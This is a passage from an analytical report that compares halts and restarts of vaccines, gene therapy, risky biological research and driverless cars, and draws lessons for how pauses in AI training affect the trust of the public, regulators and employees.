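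The pause applied to the whole country, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, followed daily answers from 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off after the restart. This pattern gives no sign that the pause increased hesitancy. But willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the sample every day, which raises the hesitant share among those who remain even if nobody changes their mind.

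Questioning the same people twice avoids this problem. Northwestern University (2021) described a follow-up survey of 1,143 unvaccinated people, conducted between 17 and 19 April, during the pause. Their attitudes were stable, with a slight shift in favour of vaccination. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy in US Census Bureau surveys, though people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety.

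The main contrary finding comes from Kohler's (2022) Stanford honours thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, which estimated that the pause led to 1.2 million fewer first doses a week and that 11 million fewer Americans had been vaccinated by mid-June. Vaccination did slow after the pause, but the estimate depends on how quickly the model assumes it would have slowed anyway. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to the country running out of people eager to be vaccinated. Surveys that found stable intentions fit that explanation better, but they cannot rule out a smaller effect, because people may say they still intend to get vaccinated and then put it off.

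Views of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine itself did worsen. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the official explanation to 557 unvaccinated adults in two groups. Nearly half said the pause had reduced their confidence in that vaccine's safety, while about three quarters said it had not changed their intentions about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Lifting the pause seems to have done little to improve the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's reputation, since KFF, a health research organisation, found no significant change in views of its safety afterwards.

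The explanation referred to "a small number of reports" without giving the figure, which was six. Asked to guess it, 69 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of the other said 100 or more. This supports the road-salting experiment's lesson that people judge a warning better when they have the number. A company that says it halted training after "several incidents" may lead outsiders to imagine far more than there were.

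Salmon and colleagues came closest to measuring trust in the body that ordered the halt. After reading about the pause, 34 per cent of respondents said it had increased their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety, 40 per cent reported no effect, and about a quarter said their trust had fallen. The answers depended heavily on people's existing opinions of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the two agencies that ordered the pause.

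| Effect of the pause on trust in safety monitoring | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted it more | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Trusted it less | 13.3% | 51.6% |

Both reactions can be reasonable. People who think the CDC is honest will see a halt over six cases as proof that it watches closely, while people who think it hides problems will wonder how bad this one must be for the CDC to admit it. If AI halts work the same way, the average effect of a halt on trust could be close to zero even as admirers and critics move further apart.

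Few people had to decide whether to trust a second halt of either vaccine. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine, but by then hardly anyone was choosing it. Nobody appears to have measured whether the 2021 restart made people doubt that decision.

### Elevidys

Sarepta Therapeutics, an American drug company, sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys the muscles of boys and young men, who usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens. By June 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy to patients who could not walk. In July the public learned of a third death, of a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that uses the same virus to deliver its genes.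 According to the FDA, he died 80 days after treatment. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), a patients' organisation, reported that Sarepta said it had told the agency promptly.

On Friday 18 July the FDA halted several of Sarepta's trials and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The FDA announced that the company "refused to do so." Sarepta planned to keep supplying younger patients who could still walk, none of whom had died of liver failure. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal highly unusual. On Monday Sarepta agreed to pause shipments from the end of 22 July.

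This halt revealed very little about how much Sarepta cared about safety. Value the Markets' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* quotes a note to investors in which analyst Ritu Baral said that defying the FDA would have "irreparably damaged" the company's relationship with it. Even a careless company would have complied to avoid that damage. The June halt is better evidence of concern for safety, because Sarepta stopped treating a profitable group of patients before the regulator demanded it, though only after a second death.

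The restart came much sooner than outsiders expected. Baral had predicted a pause of three to six months. On 28 July, six days after the pause began, the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, and the company did so. The FDA had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys and concluded that the treatment was probably not the cause.

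Sarepta restarted shipments before it had met the condition it gave when it paused them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025) reported that the company would use the pause to answer the FDA's questions and complete changes to the safety label, but the new label did not arrive until November. However, the FDA had recommended the restart, so it would be unfair to say that Sarepta broke its word.

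The FDA's credibility is harder to assess. It asked for a complete halt and ten days later supported a partial restart. The Brazilian finding could justify that change, since it cleared the therapy of the only suspected death among patients who could walk. But the agency was also under heavy pressure from patients' families and conservative politicians. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the day after the restart and was back within two weeks. Outsiders had some reason to suspect that the FDA had given in, and the agency published too little of its reasoning to settle the matter.

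The June halt is still in place for patients who cannot walk. In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk and added its most serious kind of safety warning, about liver failure. The new label therefore confirmed both Sarepta's decision to halt treatment for patients who cannot walk and its objection to halting for everyone. Sarepta has since begun to test whether an additional drug that suppresses the immune system would make the treatment safe enough for the excluded patients.

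Investors have not recovered their losses. Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reported that the company had lost most of its market value in two years, Elevidys sales were declining and new competitors were emerging. Michael Severino became chief executive on 28 July 2026, exactly a year after the restart. The halt and restart probably explain little of this decline. Sarepta had already laid off 500 people before it stopped all shipments, and the deaths and the narrower label would have reduced sales however the company had handled the halt.

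### Four halts in biological research

Scientists and governments have also halted research that might create a new hazard. These halts resemble a pause in AI training more than drug suspensions do, because the danger is largely hypothetical when work stops and nobody can count injuries to decide when to resume.

| Halt | Who set the restart condition | What it required | How long the halt lasted |
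|---|---|---|---|
| Some genetic engineering, July 1974 | Eleven scientists | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to contain them | About seven months |
| Work on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, January 2012 | The researchers | Time for public discussion and government review, put at 60 days | Just over a year |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, October 2014 | US government | A federal policy for deciding what to fund | Three years and two months |
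| US funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, May 2025 | US president | A replacement policy, due within 120 days | Past the September 2025 deadline |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. The request had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

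The condition was only partly met. Nobody had measured the hazards by February 1975, so the participants estimated them and chose precautions to match. Scientists resumed work under tighter rules than before the halt. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when no harm had appeared.

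In a 2008 essay in Nature, Berg credited the scientists' openness with building trust, noting that more than a tenth of those at Asilomar were journalists. The scientists had stopped before anyone was hurt or any government told them to, which is what the AI commentator roon asked of AI companies in 2026. Asilomar also gave later scientists a model. After a cheap method of gene editing became available, Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, were among those who in 2015 urged researchers not to make heritable changes to human embryos.

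Critics reply that the organisers won agreement by leaving out the hardest questions. The organisers confined the meeting mainly to laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar let scientists define the risks in terms they could manage themselves, when the public should have had a say in what the technology was for. Omitting weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then secretly setting up a programme that would apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. A wider agenda would probably not have exposed that programme, but it might have led governments to look for one.

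Events soon after the restart give each side some support. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of experiment at Harvard and MIT despite the new NIH guidelines. It let them resume in 1977, after a panel of residents with no stake in the research studied the question and recommended extra safeguards. The scientists' own restart had not convinced their neighbours, but they accepted a restart that they had examined themselves. The 2015 appeal was less successful than the 1974 one, since at least one researcher did not feel bound by it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create gene-edited twins.

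The H5N1 halt began under more pressure. In late 2011, news emerged that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made bird flu able to pass between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board asked them to withhold the details. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work to give governments and others time to discuss it. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting the next month supported extending the halt, which lasted until 23 January 2013.

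The halt lasted ten months longer than planned, which should have made it more credible, as with Google's long suspension of Gemini's images of people. When the researchers ended the halt, they said that its aims had been met in some countries, and that scientists should not resume work where governments, including the US government, had not yet decided their rules.

But the aims only required holding a discussion, which was easy to do. The researchers never promised to show that the work was safe, and the people who would benefit from the restart also decided when there had been enough discussion. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other scientists announced plans for similar research on another bird flu virus, H7N9. Opponents could conclude that a year of debate had changed little besides the paperwork.

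The US government, rather than researchers, imposed the next halt. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause as well. The halt was prompted by a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including possible exposure of CDC staff to anthrax, so the 2013 restart was not the immediate cause. But critics of the bird flu work had been campaigning since it resumed, and the accidents drew attention to their concerns. If the government had trusted the earlier arrangement, it could have asked flu researchers for another voluntary halt without stopping funding.

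Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that the halt had stopped 21 projects and that the agency later exempted ten of them. The rest remained paused until 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a policy requiring a panel to review the riskiest proposals before they received funding. The policy met the restart condition as written but did not establish that any particular experiment was safe. In 2019 the journal Science revealed that the panel had approved projects in the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, approvals the government had not announced. Outsiders who had waited more than three years for a better system of review then learned that the panel made its decisions in private.

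President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 took the same form as the 2014 halt, suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House replaced the existing rules. In the order, Trump blamed the previous administration for weak oversight, though a stricter policy written under that administration had been due to take effect the next day. Institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

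Distrust of how the government had supervised the research since 2017 contributed to the new halt, but the COVID-19 pandemic probably mattered more. Many of the order's supporters believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, a question that remains unresolved. They would have wanted a halt even if the 2014 halt had ended with an excellent review system.

Carrying out the order has been slow and contentious. In July 2025 Nature reported that the NIH had classed more than 40 projects, including studies of tuberculosis, as possibly dangerous and was seeking to suspend them. The government missed its early September deadline for the replacement policy. Researchers whose work has stopped cannot restart it by making it safer, because the order makes resumption depend on that policy, which only the government can write.

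## Halts and restarts of driverless cars

People can see when a company's driverless cars return to the road, so the company cannot restart as quietly as an AI laboratory can. Regulators can also order a halt and decide when it ends. Uber, Cruise and Waymo stopped their cars after crashes or dangerous mistakes, and Uber and Cruise later gave up building robotaxis.

### Uber

Uber had already paused and resumed testing once before the halt it is remembered for. On 24 March 2017, another driver failed to give way to one of its self-driving Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, and the Volvo ended up on its side. Uber stopped testing in all three of its test cities and restarted within three days. The police blamed the other driver, so a careful company could reasonably have restarted that soon.

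On the night of 18 March 2018, also in Tempe, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber immediately halted all its road tests. Arizona's governor withdrew the company's permission to test about a week later, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation for good.

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, after Pennsylvania's transport department authorised it. The cars drove a loop of about a mile near the company's offices, at no more than 25 miles an hour, on weekdays, in daylight and in good weather. Two employees sat in the front of each car instead of one. Uber also left on Volvo's automatic braking, which it had previously switched off whenever its own software was driving.

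The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes in the United States, did not publish its conclusions until November 2019, eleven months after the restart. It found that the distracted employee was the immediate cause of the crash, but it blamed an inadequate safety culture for Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its test drivers. The software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

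Outsiders therefore had to judge the restart before they had the official account of what had gone wrong. The limits on the restart partly made up for this, because a slow car with two people watching it can do little harm even if the repair is poor.

Distrust of the restart does not seem to have ended Uber's self-driving programme. Investors put $1 billion into the unit in April 2019, and California gave it a new testing permit in February 2020. In December 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides, and Uber was trying to stop losing money. Uber had lost time to its rivals during the nine-month halt, but a unit years away from earning revenue would have been an obvious candidate for sale even without the halt.

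### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was in trouble with California regulators before its most serious crash. In August 2023, within days of getting permission to run a paid service around the clock in San Francisco, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to a California State Assembly document. It chose a milder measure, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

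On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The department later said that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging or shown video of it, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials over a poor internet connection. It also found that they had not mentioned the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it.

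The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other city two days later, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. Its chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise resumed operations gradually, starting in April 2024 with human-driven cars in Phoenix. In May it began letting the software drive there, with an employee ready to take over. By autumn it had expanded these tests to other cities, but it never resumed driverless rides. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

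Cruise kept its cars running for three weeks after the collision and halted only when the DMV suspended its permits, so an early restart cannot explain why California lost trust in the company. The restart in 2024 was cautious and caused little controversy. It is harder to tell how much of the damage came from the crash and how much from Cruise's lack of candour. The pedestrian was badly hurt, and the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described everything on the first day. But Cruise paid federal fines for its incomplete and false reports, and the contrast with August suggests that the DMV preferred to keep Cruise on the road when it could.

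The lack of candour may have contributed to the closure by prolonging the halt. California had suspended only Cruise's permits, which left Waymo, Cruise's main rival, free to grow. The investor Reilly Brennan, quoted in Techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023), called the suspension "a line item veto, not a blanket AV policy". By the autumn of 2024, Waymo was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week, while Cruise was giving none.

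### Waymo's freeway halts

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that oversees vehicle recalls, shows that problems began before the first halt reported in the press. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it responded to closures.

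The committee must have relaxed that restriction within a month, because on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The next day the committee imposed a second restriction, which would last until the company had identified the causes and "appropriately addressed" them. Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) reported the nationwide freeway halt on 21 May. Waymo had also paused its Atlanta service over a separate problem with flooded roads.

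Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and, by its own account, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Journalists put the return a month later. Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) expected cars on Bay Area freeways within days. Waymo may have begun in June with employees or empty cars. The halt lasted five or ten weeks, depending on what counts as a restart.

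Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

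California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order became public only on 17 November. By 18 November, Waymo had also halted driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

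In May, Waymo halted the day after seven cars went astray. It kept driving on freeways after the incidents of 5, 6 and 9 November, and the halt in California that month was the regulator's decision. The November halt is therefore weaker evidence that Waymo is willing to stop, although it was not legally required to halt in the other states.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that mishandle directions from police or emergency workers at junctions. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem, so it was keeping its driverless cars off freeways while still testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

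### Whether the same fault came back

The cars made the same dangerous mistake in November as in May, and at least part of the cause seems to be the same. Waymo's June filing attributed the May mistake to software that failed to recognise construction zones and put avoiding other hazards first. The November recall report also describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but it is unclear whether the software had again put avoiding other hazards first. The attempt to pass the police was a different fault. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

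Waymo had by then tried to correct the problem in April, June and early November, and cars entered closed lanes after each attempt. The failure of the repair is better evidence against the restart than how quickly Waymo restarted, as was also the case with OpenAI's August controls.

Rare mistakes are hard to find in testing, so the failures do not show that Waymo was careless. The company told SFist (2026) that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If a car made the mistake once in 10,000 passes, a team that tested the repair on 1,000 passes would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and the full fleet could then produce one every day. The team might restart in good faith with the fault still there. But after the June repair failed, Waymo had good reason to test the next one much harder.

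There is some evidence of a wider pattern. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the repair for that recall also failed. Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

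### The safety cost of halting

Waymo's defenders can argue that halting its service puts people in more danger. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or roughly 3.1 fewer per million miles.

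Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the counties where the cars operate, not with the national average. In papers published before the freeway service opened, its researchers estimated human crash rates from police records in those counties, adjusting for the particular areas the cars visit and for unreported injury crashes. They compared the cars with human driving on ordinary streets, so the results are a poor guide to how safe the cars are on freeways.

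Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also noted in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so many of those miles were driven by earlier versions of its cars. A good average can also hide a new fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general claim with a smaller figure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes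 (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

If these figures are even roughly right, a complete halt would lead to more injuries. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If the average ride is five miles and every passenger switched to a human driver, each week of the halt would add about eight injury crashes.

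The November halt affects only freeways, and many passengers can still take a Waymo by a slower route. Suppose that the halt moves 300,000 miles a week to human drivers, that they have one injury crash per million miles on freeways, and that Waymo's cars would have had 80 per cent fewer. Ten weeks of halting would then add 2.4 injury crashes. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November, and at that rate they would do so about 19 more times in ten weeks. On these assumptions, the halt prevents more injury crashes than it adds only if more than about one in eight of those entries would injure somebody.

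None of the 11 entries caused a collision. Even if each entry had a one-in-eight chance of causing one, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of seeing none in 11, so the record is too short to establish how risky the entries are. A crash count also doesn't measure severity, and a car that drives at speed into a road crew could kill several people who never chose to ride in it. The halt seems justified to me for these reasons, though less strongly than the phrase "imminent hazard" suggests.

 

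In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could eventually save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. A halt that delays the technology everywhere could therefore cause more harm than it prevents. But a company that keeps driving with a known fault may cause an accident that delays the technology for longer than a halt would, as Cruise did to its own programme. This argument also gave Uber little reason not to halt its tests in 2018, because the company had no evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers.

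When a driverless car company has a good safety record, a quick restart is weaker evidence of whether the company is careful or careless. A careful company that believes its service saves lives has a strong reason to resume as soon as it can.

### Riders and public opinion

No survey has measured whether people believed a later halt less because an earlier one had ended quickly. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, just after the death in Tempe, and was still 71 per cent in January 2019, after Uber's restart. It was 68 per cent in early 2023 and 66 per cent a year later, so the Cruise collision and suspension had no visible effect. The question measures fear of the cars, which a fatal crash could raise however the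 company handled its halt.

Waymo does not seem to have lost many passengers. American Bazaar (2026) refers to 500,000 paid rides a week in March, before the freeway halts, and the company was still giving more than half a million a week in November. That is well short of its year-end target of one million, but a shortage of cars or slower expansion could explain the gap as easily as lost trust. Passengers are also the people least likely to distrust the cars, and ridership would not reflect a loss of trust among road workers.

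### What regulators asked for the second time

Regulators usually set stricter terms after a company's later halt or incident than after the earlier one. For example, California's DMV reinstated the permit of Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company that tested driverless cars in the state, on condition that a safety driver sat in the car. It later suspended the permit again over those drivers' safety records.

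| Company | After the earlier incident | After the later incident |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2017: the company restarted by its own decision within three days | 2018: Arizona withdrew permission; Pennsylvania authorised limited tests nine months later |
| Pony.ai | The DMV reinstated its permit but required a safety driver | The DMV suspended the permit again, then reinstated it |
| Cruise | August 2023: half the fleet stayed on the road | October 2023: the DMV suspended all driverless permits with no end date |
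| Waymo | May 2026: the company halted and restarted by its own decision | November 2026: the DMV barred it from freeways until it proves that the cars are safe there |

For Uber and Cruise, the later incident was also much worse, which is enough to explain the stricter terms. Waymo is a better test because its incidents in May and November were similar and the company reported no collisions in November. In the spring, by its own account, Waymo voluntarily restricted freeway driving and informed regulators. In November the DMV took over the decision. It now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision. It said the earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

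The DMV had also gained new powers. Sierra Daily News describes new state regulations that give it more enforcement tools and require more data from companies. In 2023 it could only suspend a permit or leave it alone. If those had still been its only options, it might have hesitated to take every Waymo off California's streets over a fault confined to freeways. Some of the difference between May and November may therefore reflect better tools as well as lower trust.

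## How employees and regulators respond to repeated halts

California's regulators had to judge Waymo's repairs by what the company told them and how its cars behaved on the road. A company's employees know more, including what a halt interrupted, whether the repair worked and who was pressing for a restart. They are also likely to notice the next hazard first, so a developer that loses their trust may stop getting its earliest warnings.

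### What workers infer from their managers

The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the term "safety climate" in *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980) to describe workers' shared view of how much safety really matters where they work. Almost every employer says that safety comes first, so workers learn little from the slogan. In Zohar's account, they watch what managers do when safety conflicts with output, for example when a faulty machine is holding up a late order. They judge by the pattern of many such decisions, so one early restart should matter less than repeated early restarts.

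Zohar first surveyed 20 workers in each of 20 Israeli factories, and found that safety inspectors gave higher ratings to factories whose workers thought safety mattered more. In *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (2000), he measured safety climate in 53 work groups at one manufacturer, then counted minor injuries over the next five months. Groups that thought their supervisor put safety first had fewer injuries, even after he allowed for how risky their jobs were. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies and found a correlation of -0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents, where 0 means no link and -1 means a perfect inverse one.

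Injuries also affect safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. If OpenAI staff thought less of the company's priorities after July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face could explain the change even if the halt and restart had no effect.

A worker's immediate boss also matters a great deal. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (2005), Zohar and Luria studied 36 factories and found that company-wide priorities affected workers' behaviour through the climate in each work group. A chief executive's early restart might therefore have little effect on an engineer whose own team leader still stops unsafe work.

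### Stop-work authority

Some employers give every worker the right to halt a job that looks dangerous, known as stop-work authority. US rules require it on offshore oil platforms. Anyone on board may stop the work without fear of reprisal. The person with ultimate authority on the platform decides when the danger has passed and records the decision to resume in writing. OpenAI has a similar but narrower rule that teams should pause an activity if they cannot explain a critical alert within 30 minutes.

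Workers who have the right to stop work may not use it. Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that right, but in April 2010 they carried on after a pressure test gave alarming results. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. The New York Times later reported that in a confidential survey of the crew the month before the blowout, only about half of those interviewed felt they could report potentially risky actions without reprisal.

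Toyota's car factories show that quick restarts need not discourage people from raising an alarm. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes over. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, and most interruptions are brief. The worker has no reason to think management ignored the warning, because someone came and dealt with it.

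### Why people stop reporting hazards

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed that silence becomes widespread when employees share the beliefs that speaking up is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. They traced these beliefs partly to managers who fear criticism and assume they know best. They and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). In that small sample, 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and about a quarter gave futility as a reason.

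A poor safety climate is also associated with less reporting. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the injuries that 38 construction contractors reported with medical records from the same site. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81 per cent of the injuries they should have reported, while those with a good one left out 47 per cent. Companies may have hidden some of these injuries, so the gap does not only reflect workers' failure to report them.

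In *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 hospital doctors and nurses in South Australia. Lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting, cited by 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses.

### From a restart to the next report

An early restart could encourage both of Morrison and Milliken's beliefs. Suppose an engineer values preventing a real harm at 100 and rates the awkwardness and career risk of reporting a possible hazard at 4. The engineer thinks managers would act properly on 60 per cent of reports. Reporting is then worthwhile if the hazard has more than a 6.7 per cent chance of being real (4 ÷ 60).

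Managers then end a halt while the engineer knows that the fault is still there. The engineer now expects them to act properly on only 30 per cent of reports, so the threshold for reporting a warning sign doubles to a 13.3 per cent chance that the hazard is real. If the chances for the signs engineers notice are spread evenly between 0 and 25 per cent, the share of real hazards that go unreported rises from 7 to 28 per cent.

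Outsiders could easily mistake this for an improvement. Engineers would report only the stronger signs, so the share of reports that concern real hazards would rise from 16 to about 19 per cent. The company would have fewer false alarms to explain, and its halts would seem better judged.

Now suppose the halt is just as short, but managers tell the engineers what the investigation found, what was repaired and why they accept the remaining risk. They also thank the person who raised the alarm. The engineer's confidence rises to 80 per cent, the burden of reporting falls to 2, and the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. Only 1 per cent of real hazards go unreported, though managers have many more weak warnings to investigate.

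If the alarm was false, the explanation has to make clear that reporting it was reasonable, or it will embarrass the person who spoke up. The numbers here are invented. The studies above support separate steps in the argument, but none compared the number of reports before and after an early restart.

### AI company staff in 2026

Staff at AI companies expressed their views several times in 2026, but seldom about a restart. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. On 28 July, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed its first halt, the statement had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so it cannot be a reaction to how that halt ended. It later reached 1,386 signatures.

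The letter shows what many staff thought before the halts. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People who believed this would have expected any company's halt to be short, whether or not its managers were sincere. Amodei and several other senior executives also signed, but in Zohar's terms their signatures count for less than how they acted when the next incident interrupted a training run.

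The researchers who left in late summer did not complain about restarts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

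Joe Benton gave the fullest reasons for leaving. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He left at about the end of August, when Anthropic's summer halt was largely over, and he may well have known about it before the public did, but his essay mentions neither the halt nor the restart. He wanted companies to report incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and was going to join METR to show that independent checks are possible.

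Mrinank Sharma's earlier departure from Anthropic comes closer to what Zohar had in mind. Sharma led the company's safeguards research until February 2026. In his farewell message, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He was judging how the company handles conflicts between goals, but he wrote this months before the training halts.

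### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

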